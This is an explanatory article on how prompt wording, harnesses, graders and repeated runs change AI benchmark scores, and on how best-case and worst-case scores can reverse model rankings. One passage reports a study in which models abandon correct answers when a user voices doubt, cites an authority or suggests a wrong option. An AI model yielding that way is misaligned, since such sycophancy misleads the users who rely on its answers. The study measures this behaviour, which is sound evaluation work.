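# Best-case and worst-case scores in choosing between AI models

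## What best-case and worst-case scores measure

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies, governments and researchers use benchmark scores to compare models, usually by reading one score per model off a leaderboard. Rewording the instructions, using different test software or simply running the test again can change that score. A model's best-case score is the highest it reaches over a stated set of such variations, and its worst-case score is the lowest.

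The table below gives the scores, in percent, of two invented models on one test. Each model has three scores, one for each of three prompts that give the same instructions in different words.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 78 | 75 | 72 |

Model A has the highest score in the table, but model B has a higher average (75 against 66.7) and a much higher worst score. A leaderboard would put A 12 points ahead if the test's designers happened to publish prompt 1, and B 5 points ahead if they published prompt 2. A firm that will run the model behind a single prompt of its own, and can test that prompt first, has reason to want A. If a firm's customers type their own requests, it cannot count on them finding prompt 1, so A's worst score of 40 matters more to it than A's best score of 90.

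### Why one model gets many scores

A prompt is the text that a model receives. For a test with hundreds of questions, testers write a prompt template, a string of instructions with gaps where software inserts each question. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tried a range of models on templates such as "Write a word that does not contain the letter", followed by a gap for the letter. A paraphrase is another template with the same meaning, such as that sentence with "have" in place of "contain". Changing that one word lowered the score of Falcon-7B, a small open model of the time, from 81% to 19%.

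A prompt edit that helps one model also doesn't reliably help another. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compares an original prompt with 26 paraphrases on 120 tasks, using five models, mostly from 2024. The median gain from a paraphrase was little more than 1%. On summarization, though, changes to the forms of words raised the score of the large model Command R+ by 23.6% and cut that of the much smaller LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4%.

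Newer models' scores can vary far less with the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 paper on the American law-school admission test, compares three conditions: no added prompt, a prompt that casts the model as an expert, and one that constrains the format of the answer. Frontier models scored between 97% and 99% in all three. On a set of 1,037 questions, no model's results differed significantly between conditions. A further statistical test put any difference close to zero for the frontier models but was inconclusive for the small models. The score of a model that gets 98% of an exam right has little room to vary, so the result is weaker evidence about tests on which the same models still struggle.

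Prompt wording can still matter a good deal on open-ended work. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. One model averaged 5.16 under the benchmark's own wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five handwritten paraphrases. Reporting only the standard score would have given the model's lowest result. Each paraphrase had only ten responses, so the difference between 5.16 and 5.27 could be chance, but the difference between 5.16 and 7.97 is harder to explain that way.

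Wording is one of several things that can change a score. Another is the harness, the software that presents the test to the model, manages its tools and context, and collects its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the whole test and adds up the results, from an agent harness, which lets a model act over many steps by calling tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts of an agent harness: a loop that keeps the model going, tools, management of what the model has in view, and control over execution. Here "harness" means either kind, since both can change the score. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, The Decoder's article on work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the agent harness alone can change GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench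 Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

Settings inside the harness also affect scores. One is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Epoch AI compared four popular testing libraries and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, along with different prompt wordings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The computers that run the test can affect scores too. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks at a computer's command line, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's setup was shutting down each task's container as soon as it exceeded its memory or processor allowance.

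A score also depends on the grader, which marks each answer right or wrong. The grader can be a string match, a suite of software tests, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. A strict string match may fail a correct answer in an unexpected format, so a prompt change that affects only the format can look like a change in ability.

Finally, the same model under the same prompt can score differently on a second run, even at temperature zero, partly because of how the provider batches requests. These differences are large enough to obscure many comparisons. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a tester with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, while a tester with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from a better harness are smaller than a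 dozen points.

There is no standard set of choices that would resolve these problems. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

### Ceiling, floor and the scores between them

A condition is one complete way of running a test: the prompt wording, answer format, test software, settings and number of attempts. It excludes the grader, because the marking criteria should be the same for every model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that testers always keep these criteria the same. It recommends that they decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what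 they want to learn, because testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a good one.

Let M be a model, C a set of m conditions, and s(M, c) the percentage of questions that M answers correctly under condition c. Let c₀ be the condition that the benchmark's designers happened to fix, here prompt 1. The scores for the two invented models are then:

| Score | Definition | Model A | Model B |
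|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | the largest s(M, c) over all c in C | 90 | 78 |
| Average | the sum of s(M, c) over all c in C, divided by m | 66.7 | 75 |
| Floor | the smallest s(M, c) over all c in C | 40 | 72 |
| Single-prompt score | s(M, c₀) | 90 | 78 |
| Spread | ceiling minus floor | 50 | 6 |

The ceiling and the average correspond to two metrics that Mizrahi and colleagues define. Where their set contains only paraphrased instruction templates, C may contain any kind of condition. Their maximum performance metric is

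MaxP(M, T, I) = max over i in I of ε(M, T, i),

where T is the test, I the set of templates, and ε the model's score on T under template i, from 0 to 1. Their average performance metric is

AvgP(M, T, I) = (1/|I|) × the sum over i in I of ε(M, T, i),

where |I| is the number of templates. They recommend MaxP to a developer who will embed users' input in one fixed template and can therefore look for the template that suits the model. AvgP they recommend to the makers of new models, as a measure of how well a model copes with paraphrase. (They also combine the two into a single combined performance score.) The floor is MaxP with a minimum in place of the maximum.

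A ceiling or a floor is meaningful only relative to its set C. Adding a condition to C can never lower the ceiling or raise the floor, so a model tried under three prompts will tend to have a narrower spread than the same model tried under three hundred. The maximum is also taken separately for each model, so comparing the ceilings of A and B means comparing A under its best prompt with B under its own best prompt, which may be a different one. In the invented table, prompt 1 is the best for both.

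### The best prompt for the test or for each question

"Best score over several prompts" can mean two things, and the resulting scores can differ a lot. A tester can calculate the model's score on the whole test with each prompt and take the highest. Or the tester can count a question as right if the model answered it correctly with any of the prompts, then calculate the score across all questions. The worst score can also be calculated in either way.

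For example, on a test of four questions, a model might answer questions 1 to 3 correctly with prompt 1 and questions 2 to 4 correctly with prompt 2.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Right under at least one prompt | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
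| Right under both prompts | no | yes | yes | no | 50% |

For the same model and the same eight answers, the ceiling and floor are both 75% when calculated prompt by prompt, so the spread is zero. When they are calculated question by question, the ceiling is 100% and the floor is 50%, which gives a spread of 50 points.

The five possible scores always stand in this order:

all-conditions-correct score ≤ worst single condition ≤ average ≤ best single condition ≤ any-condition-correct score

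If a model gets a question right under every condition, it gets that question right under the worst condition, so the share of such questions cannot exceed the worst condition's score. Any question it gets right under the best condition is also right under at least one condition, so the share of questions right under at least one condition cannot be lower than the best condition's score. The average of the conditions' scores lies between the worst and the best. The same order holds when answers earn partial marks, with each question's lowest mark replacing "right under all" and its highest mark replacing "right under any".

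The gap between the outer and inner scores depends on whether the prompts fail on the same questions. If both prompts had failed only on question 4, all five scores would be 75%. In the table they fail on different questions, so the outer scores are as far apart as they can be for two prompts that each score 75%.

This is enough to reverse the ranking of models A and B again. Suppose the test in the opening table has 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right under prompt 3, the same 40 and 30 more under prompt 2, and those 70 and 20 more under prompt 1. Its any-condition-correct score is 90 and its all-conditions-correct score is 40, the same as its ceiling and floor. Model B misses 22, 25 and 28 questions under the three prompts, and each miss is on a different question. It therefore gets every question right under at least one prompt but only 25 right under all three, so its scores are 100 and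 25. B now has the higher best-case score and A the higher worst-case score, although the six prompt scores are unchanged. A "worst-case score" reported without the order of calculation is therefore missing information that can determine which model scores higher.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set and had GPT-4 Turbo judge models' answers against its own. They recorded the best and worst result for each request, then averaged each over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat, a leading open model of 2023, had a best score of 54.86%, an average of 29.18% and a worst of 9.38%. Because each request had its own paraphrases, no single prompt produced the 9.38% score across the whole set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) nonetheless describes the 45.48-point difference as the gap between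 the model's best and worst prompt, which a reader could easily take to mean two particular prompts.

The best and worst results on each question also depend partly on luck. A model with a 75% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, whatever the wording, would get about 4% of questions right under all eleven prompts (0.75 to the power of 11) and nearly all of them right under at least one. That spread of about 96 points would come entirely from chance. To separate luck from sensitivity to wording, a tester has to repeat each prompt unchanged and see how much the answers vary.

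The distinction shrinks for models that rarely fail. If a model scores at least 97% under each of three prompts, as the frontier models did on the law-school test, it misses at most 3% of the questions under each. It therefore misses at most 9% under one or more of the prompts and answers at least 91% correctly under all three.

The best single condition is the only one of the two ceilings that a firm can deploy as it stands. The firm finds the best prompt on questions whose answers it knows, checks it on new ones, and uses it from then on. The any-condition-correct score requires oracle selection, which means choosing, for each question, a prompt that yields the right answer. The right answer isn't known in deployment, so this selection is impossible there unless a reliable check can recognise a correct result. In the four-question example, 100% is therefore the most that any method of choosing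 between the two prompts could score, while a firm that used either prompt alone would score 75%.

The two floors suit different situations. If a firm has to fix one prompt without testing it, the score in the worst single condition is the lowest it could get. The all-conditions-correct score fits a service whose users write their own requests, because it gives the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording in the set. Cao and colleagues used the best and worst scores for each request with such users in mind. Real requests often do not separate into a standing instruction and an input, and a person with one question has no set of marked examples on which to tune the phrasing. The all-conditions-correct score is still a strict measure, because users who picked wordings at random would on average get the average score, and would get the floor only if every one of them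 chose a bad wording.

The same two calculations apply to repeated attempts under one prompt. In that setting, they are usually called pass@k, which measures success in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, which measures success in all k.

### Earlier worst-case measures

Machine-learning researchers were measuring worst cases before anyone compared chatbots by prompt. To measure worst-group accuracy, for example, they divide the test questions into groups, calculate the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. This gives the minimum across kinds of question, with the way of asking held fixed. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this measure to identify image classifiers that relied on the wrong clue. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most birds on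 the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A classifier with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. When they trained for the worst group instead, with strong limits on how closely the classifier could fit its training data, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and average accuracy fell only to 96.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues also warn that if the set of possible test situations is too broad, the worst case becomes one that will never occur, and a model built for it will be needlessly pessimistic. They avoided this by using prior knowledge of which false clues were likely to define their groups. For a language model, the equivalent is to leave out prompts that no user would write.

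A second line of work altered the inputs. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) advises evaluators to report performance under both average and worst-case alterations, and to look for the worst case even where an attack is unlikely, since it may reveal a hidden weakness. Stanford's HELM, a broad test suite for language models, applied a mild form of this to text. Its robustness metric, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines it, makes small changes to each question, such as misspellings and altered capitalisation, and records the model's worst result across the versions. The score is the average of these worst results over all questions. HELM's designers left out deliberate attacks because finding the most damaging change would have taken too many queries to each model. The metric also did not cover rewordings of the task, because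 HELM used one instruction template per task, a practice that Mizrahi and colleagues later criticised.

Current guidance includes the older idea but no single formula. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. It also says that how evaluators combine several results on one question changes what the test measures, and asks them to document that method alongside the metric.

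## Published comparisons in which the two rankings disagree

A ranking reversal occurs when one model beats another on one score but loses to it on a different one. Of the two invented models, A leads by 12 points on the ceiling and B leads by 32 points on the floor. Published results on real models also contain reversals, though in many of them one of the two leads is too small to mean much. Researchers rarely test ceilings against floors directly. Most measure how a ranking changes from one prompt to the next, or report each model's best and worst scores without checking whether the differences between models could be due to chance.

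### Rankings under different prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the largest of the early studies, with 20 models, 39 tasks from three benchmarks and about 6.5 million test instances. The main experiment tested 16 open models, and a smaller one tested four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased each task's instruction, and a member of the team checked the paraphrases by hand. That left about 240 templates per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, which has harder reasoning problems. For the third benchmark, BIG-bench Lite, they used 7 to 12 templates per task that other researchers had written by hand.

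Each template produces its own ranking of the models. To measure how far these rankings agree, the team used a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12 × the sum over i of (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of templates, n the number of models, Rᵢ the sum of model i's ranks over all templates, and R̄ the mean of those sums. W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking. Rankings that have nothing in common give a value near 0, or more exactly 1/m on average. In the invented table, model A ranks first under prompt 1 and second under prompts 2 and 3, so its ranks add up to 5 and B's add up to 4. W is then 12 × (0.25 + 0.25) / (9 × 6), or 0.11.

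W measures how closely single-prompt rankings agree, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the ceiling and floor rankings agree. If W equals 1 and there are no ties, the two rankings must be the same. In that case, if A beats B under one template, it beats B under all of them. A's score under its own worst template is therefore higher than B's score under that template, which is at least as high as B's floor, so A has the higher floor. The same reasoning, applied to B's best template, shows that A has the higher ceiling. If W is below 1, the two rankings may or may not agree.

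Over the 39 tasks, W ranged from 0.271, for writing a word that lacks a given letter, to 0.913, for a logical deduction task. It was at most 0.540 on the LMENTRY tasks and at least 0.628 on the BIG-bench Hard tasks. The answer format may explain part of this gap, because the team added an example of the expected format to the BIG-bench Hard templates. The team also picked the ten LMENTRY tasks with the lowest published scores, so the low W values are not typical of benchmarks in general.

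The team then compared templates two at a time with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It is negative when more pairs of models swap places than keep their order. In 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased templates had a negative τ. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one template and ninth under another. These are extreme cases, though, and a set of 240 templates contains 28,680 pairs, so a single negative pair is weak evidence about how the rankings from two randomly chosen templates would compare.

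On one rhyming task in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, two small open models, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, tied for the highest maximum score, at 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. The study does not give their minimums, which must be lower than these averages. The task's templates name two words and ask which of them rhymes with a third, so a model that guessed would get about half the questions right. Averages this far below half suggest that under most templates the models didn't answer in a form that the scoring script accepted, so the gap between their maximum and average scores may have little to do with rhyme.

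Newer models still change rank, though usually over small differences in score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. The average τ between variants was 0.683 for the overall score, so roughly one pair of models in six changed order. Some models moved as many as seven places, but the typical model's score changed by only 0.034, about 14% of the distance between the best model and the worst. Models in the middle of the table had such similar scores that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others.

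*Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven open models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, while varying the worked examples in the prompt, the labels on the answer options and the task description. Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth. The team also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two leading models at the time, eight times on each of three tests, with different worked examples each time. The best and worst runs differed by up to 12 points, and the team reports a statistically significant difference for both models on all three tests. But choosing the most extreme of the 28 possible pairs of runs exaggerates significance. After a standard correction for that choice, only the two 12-point differences remain significant.

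*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports best and worst scores across 58 prompts. Six models rated the quality of research under these prompts and were scored by how well their ratings correlated with a gold standard. The strongest model had both the highest best score and the highest worst score, with correlations from 0.442 to 0.517, against 0.322 to 0.448 for its nearest rival. Two weaker models swapped places depending on which score was used, with correlations from 0.027 to 0.403 for one and from 0.210 to 0.326 for the other. Someone able to test all 58 prompts would prefer the first of these two, while someone who had to use an untested prompt would be safer with the second.

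### The best and worst wording of each request

Cao and colleagues built RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that takes the best and worst of eleven wordings separately for each request. The table gives the scores of all seven models. A score of 50 would mean that a model's answers were as good as GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Best | Average | Original wording | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 62.38 | 31.04 | 29.57 | 8.73 |
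| Llama-2-70b-chat | 54.86 | 29.18 | 32.23 | 9.38 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 52.05 | 23.97 | 27.48 | 4.83 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 45.26 | 21.82 | 24.56 | 4.22 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 43.54 | 19.52 | 25.61 | 5.42 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 39.88 | 19.96 | 17.46 | 5.44 |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 36.60 | 15.27 | 16.32 | 4.42 |

Gemma-1.1-7b-it leads on the best score and the average, while Llama-2-70b-chat, a model ten times its size, leads on the original wording and the worst score. Llama's lead on the worst score is 0.65 points, too small for this sample to show that either model is better on that measure. The reported proportions fit a set of about 100 requests, so changing a model's worst answer on a single request from a certain loss to a certain win would raise its worst score by about one point. The number of wordings matters as much, since going from ten to eleven lowered Llama's worst score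 by 0.55 points on average.

The other reversals in the table have the same weakness. Seven of the 21 pairs of models change order between the best and worst columns, and the floors in each of those pairs differ by at most 1.22 points. The table is much better evidence that all seven models had very low floors than it is for ranking them by floor.

Users could avoid bad wordings if they could recognise them in advance, so Cao and colleagues first checked whether some wordings are bad for every model. They found almost none, as the overlap between the sets of worst wordings for all seven models was close to zero. The overlap was low even within model families, at 2% among the three Llama models and 13% between the two Gemma models.

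They also calculated Kendall's W for each request, this time to measure how closely the models' rankings of the wordings agreed. The average was 0.238 for all seven models, where unrelated rankings would give 0.143. For the two Gemma models it was 0.548, which counts as strong agreement on the team's scale. But two unrelated rankings would give 0.5 on average, so the Gemma models' rankings agreed hardly more than random ones would.

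Information from inside a model did not help predict which wording would work better either. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, correlated positively with performance about as often as negatively. A small network that the team trained on the model's internal activations picked the better of two wordings about half the time, no better than chance. The team also showed models the best and worst wording of a request and asked which would lead to the better answer. The best model, Llama-2-70b-chat, chose correctly 58.92% of the time, and the others stayed near 50%.

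These experiments show that the predictors failed, but not why. One possible reason is chance, since if a wording scored worst by bad luck, no one could have predicted that from its text.

Later work supports this reading to some extent, because the effects of rewording become more predictable when averaged over many questions. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight open models, all small by current standards, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. A language model rewrote each problem in about 20 valid ways, drawn from 32 kinds of change. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7%. Ranking the kinds of change by the damage they did gave similar results across models, with an average correlation of 0.77. A tester may therefore be able to predict which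 kinds of rewording are risky, even if they can only guess the worst wording of a particular request.

Thakur and colleagues report both any-condition-correct and all-conditions-correct scores. The largest reversal in their study is on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Granite-3.3-8B solved 85.8% of the problems under at least one wording and Phi-4 solved 83.6%, but Granite solved 3.4% under every wording and Phi-4 solved 15.2%. The study's confidence intervals range from ±1.8 to ±4.4 points, so Granite's 2.2-point lead could be due to chance, but Phi-4's 11.8-point lead almost certainly isn't.

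Reversals are also uncommon. Eight models and three benchmarks allow 84 pairwise comparisons, and in eight of these the model with the higher best score has the lower worst score. In those eight cases, the lead on the best score is at most 3.4 points. On each benchmark, the model with the highest best score also has the highest worst score.

The worst-case scores may be too low. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked that the answers had stayed the same and marked the results, and the team did not compare any of this with human judgement. In one printed example, a problem about the total thickness of four books was split into a series of smaller questions. Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and this counted as a failure. The printed version is abridged and shows none of the books' measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the full version also lacked them.

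### Uneven results across questions and under pressure

A particular question can also produce a low score, even when its wording is fixed. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models on the Saudi dialect of Arabic. Native speakers wrote 31 questions about idioms, slang and customs, with a list of points a correct answer should contain. Human graders gave marks for these points and deducted marks for errors, so an answer could score below zero.

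| Model | Mean | Median | Highest | Lowest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 80.6 | −21.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 88.9 | −44.8 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 79.4 | −6.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 55.2 | 76.5 | −24.2 | 29.2 |

GPT-5.6 has the highest median and both the highest and lowest scores on any single question. Gemini 3.7 has a lower top score and about half the spread. The team concludes that a firm that cannot tolerate occasional severe failures may prefer the steadier model, even if its average is lower.

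These highs and lows come from different questions, each of which a model answered once. They are evidence of uneven knowledge, but they do not show how scores would change if someone rephrased a question. GPT-5.6's lowest score comes from one answer about a traditional kind of men's footwear, on which Kimi K3 scored 62 and Gemini 3.7 scored 55. A second attempt might have scored higher. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues do not state how many graders they used, and they did not measure whether graders agreed with one another. They acknowledge that the most common type of error in their results, misleading or unclear framing, also depends most on a grader's judgement.

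GPT-5.6's variance is about four times Gemini 3.7's. This difference is much more reliable than the order of the means because it draws on all 31 questions. The top three means lie within 2.4 points of one another, and each has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points. Changing the penalty rule can also change which model leads. If negative scores counted as zero, GPT-5.6 would average about 55 and Kimi K3 about 54.

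A larger reversal appears when a user challenges a correct answer. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reanalysed answers to 555 multiple-choice questions from seven models dating from 2025 and earlier. After each correct answer, the test continued in three separate ways: the user expressed doubt, cited an authority who disagreed, or proposed a specific wrong answer. An answer counted as robust if the model chose the right option at first and kept it in all three continuations.

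| Model | Correct at first | Correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1 | 29.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 17.4 |

GPT-4o-mini beats Llama 4 Maverick by 11.4 points on first answers but trails it by 28.3 points when answers must survive all three challenges. Each lead is more than four times the sampling error that 555 independent questions would give. Many of the questions are variants of one another, so the true error is somewhat larger, but probably not large enough to erase either lead. Claude Sonnet 4, a more recent example, starts 25.2 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and ends 0.7 points behind, effectively a tie.

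The conditions in this test are challenges from a user, so the results don't show how the models would handle paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads on both scores, so there is no trade-off at the top of the table.

### Studies in which the rankings agree

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered both the originals and the paraphrases. The team then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording at random for every question, and compared each model's score on the original questions with its median score over these versions.

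On most benchmarks, most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored lower. Scores fell for both strong and weak models, but the order of the models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation (τ) above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Two features of the design make agreement likely. A median over random mixtures of wordings measures typical performance, and lucky and unlucky wordings largely cancel out over thousands of questions. A model with a high best-case score and a low worst-case score could therefore have the same median as a steadier one. The models also differed widely in ability. Average accuracy ranged from 87% down to 24%, and six models scored at about the level of random guessing on four-option questions. No plausible paraphrase would rank a model scoring at that level above one that gets 87% right. Choosing among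 three leading models is much harder.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, likewise found that the ranking stayed stable even though scores changed greatly when the models took on different roles. It contrasts this with earlier work by Trhlik and colleagues on nine models, in which agreement between rankings depended on the trait tested. Kendall's W averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. Stable rankings on one trait or task therefore do not reliably predict stable rankings on another.

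### When a reversal is large enough to matter

When one model leads on the best score and another leads on the worst, the smaller lead is the better guide to the size of the reversal. If one lead is indistinguishable from zero, there is no trade-off. On MATH-Hard, for example, Phi-4 roughly matches Granite-3.3-8B on the best score and clearly beats it on the worst, so it is the better choice of the two whichever score matters more.

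The smallest reversals can appear even when the models' answers don't change. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, used three language models to grade the same answers. On one part of the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 50.5 and 53.0, depending on the grader, and EmbodiSafety-4B, a small specialised model, scored between 51.0 and 52.2. Gemini has the higher maximum but the lower minimum. Claude Opus 5.5 came first under all three graders.

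The table compares the leads, in percentage points, in five reversals.

| Higher best score | Higher worst score | Lead on best | Lead on worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | 11.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.7 | 9.5 | 38.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Phi-4 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | Llama-2-70b-chat | 7.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | EmbodiSafety-4B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The smaller of the two leads should exceed the change that repeating the test would produce. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from third place to sixth over three rounds of the same test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash came first each time. The number of places a model moves is a bad measure of a reversal because it depends on how many rivals have similar scores.

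The best-case and worst-case leads between GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 are both large but have very little evidence behind them, because each compares only one answer from each model. The leads of 11.4 and 28.3 points between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick summarise hundreds of questions, which makes that reversal by far the best supported of the five.

A fair comparison also requires trying equally hard to find a good condition for each model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the leaderboard. A developer who tunes the prompt only for its own model can therefore create an apparent lead without intending to mislead.

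A well-supported reversal can disappear when the set of conditions changes. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 3.9% of its correct answers when the user proposed a specific wrong one, compared with 9.9% for Llama 4 Maverick. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's losses came from expressions of doubt and appeals to authority. If the test had included only the wrong suggestions, GPT-4o-mini would have led on both scores, finishing with about 76% correct compared with about 61% for Llama 4 Maverick.

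## Choosing the test conditions and estimating both ends

The ranking of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick depended on which challenges the test included. Someone who picks the conditions after seeing the results can often get the ranking they want, so it is safer to pick them beforehand, based on the product or service in which the model will run. The tester lists what will vary there, writes the variants and checks them, runs every model on the same grid of questions and conditions, and then estimates the best-case and worst-case scores. The estimation needs the most care because the highest of several measured scores tends to be too high and the lowest too low, even if each score is right on average.

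### Conditions that the deployment can meet

The tester first makes two lists. One contains what the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, will fix. The other contains what will vary whatever the deployer does. For an insurer that plans to answer customers with a model, the lists might look like this:

| | The deployer fixes | Varies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | standing instructions | customers' requests |
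| Format | form of the answer | typed text, pasted tables, scanned letters |
| Language | language of the instructions | languages customers write in |
| Tools | which tools the model can call | time-outs, empty or garbled results |
| Settings | model version, temperature, number of attempts | changes the provider makes without notice |

A condition belongs in the set only if the deployment can meet it. If no customer writes in Finnish, a low score in Finnish lowers the floor without telling the insurer anything useful. A prompt with fifty worked examples may raise the ceiling, but that doesn't help an insurer that can't afford to send fifty examples with every request. (People who attack a system on purpose do look for wordings that no ordinary customer would use, so safeguard tests need a wider set.)

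The lists also determine how to combine the scores. Let f be one configuration that the deployer could fix, v one circumstance that could arise in use, and s(M, f, v) the score of model M when the two occur together. The deployer controls f and not v, so the most useful floor is

max over f of min over v of s(M, f, v).

A model's floor is the highest worst-case score that the deployer can get by choosing its configuration. Suppose a model scores 85 and 60 on two kinds of customer request under one configuration, and 78 and 74 under another. The lowest of the four scores is 60, but the floor is 74 because the deployer can pick the second configuration. Counting the 60 against the model would penalise it for a configuration that the deployer won't use.

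It also helps to note roughly how often each circumstance occurs, using customer logs if there are any, because taking the minimum gives a wording used by one customer in ten thousand the same influence as one used by half of them.

### Writing the paraphrases and running the grid

Most of the test conditions will usually be different wordings of a request, because there are so many ways to phrase one. Real requests are the best source. Language models can supply more, though they tend to repeat themselves, and if 90 of 100 prompts are nearly identical, the set contains little more information than a dozen prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 10,000 variants of one instruction and cut them to 100 by deleting those that were too similar.

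A person should then check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing and has the same correct answer. The problem about four books that Phi-4 refused to solve shows what can go wrong if a rewording drops a necessary fact. The check should come before anyone sees the scores, because people may be tempted to find fault with a paraphrase on which a favoured model did badly. Mistakes in marking need separate checks.

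Next, every model answers the same questions under the same conditions, the same number of times. If some answers are missing for one model, the tester should remove those questions for all of them, so that every model is still scored on the same questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 100 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. One model returned nothing for five requests, all on the same problem under the same prompt. The team dropped that problem for every model and both prompts, which left 15,840 answers on 99 problems.

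Each score in the grid needs an error bar. For N questions and R runs of each, Zhou and colleagues give the variance of a model's score as

Var(score) = (1/N) × (σ_b² + μ_w/R).

Here σ_b² measures how much the chance of success differs between questions, and μ_w measures how much results vary between runs of the same question. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both. On about 80% of the programming problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question to measure both terms, then using the rest of the budget for more questions. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more at a higher temperature.

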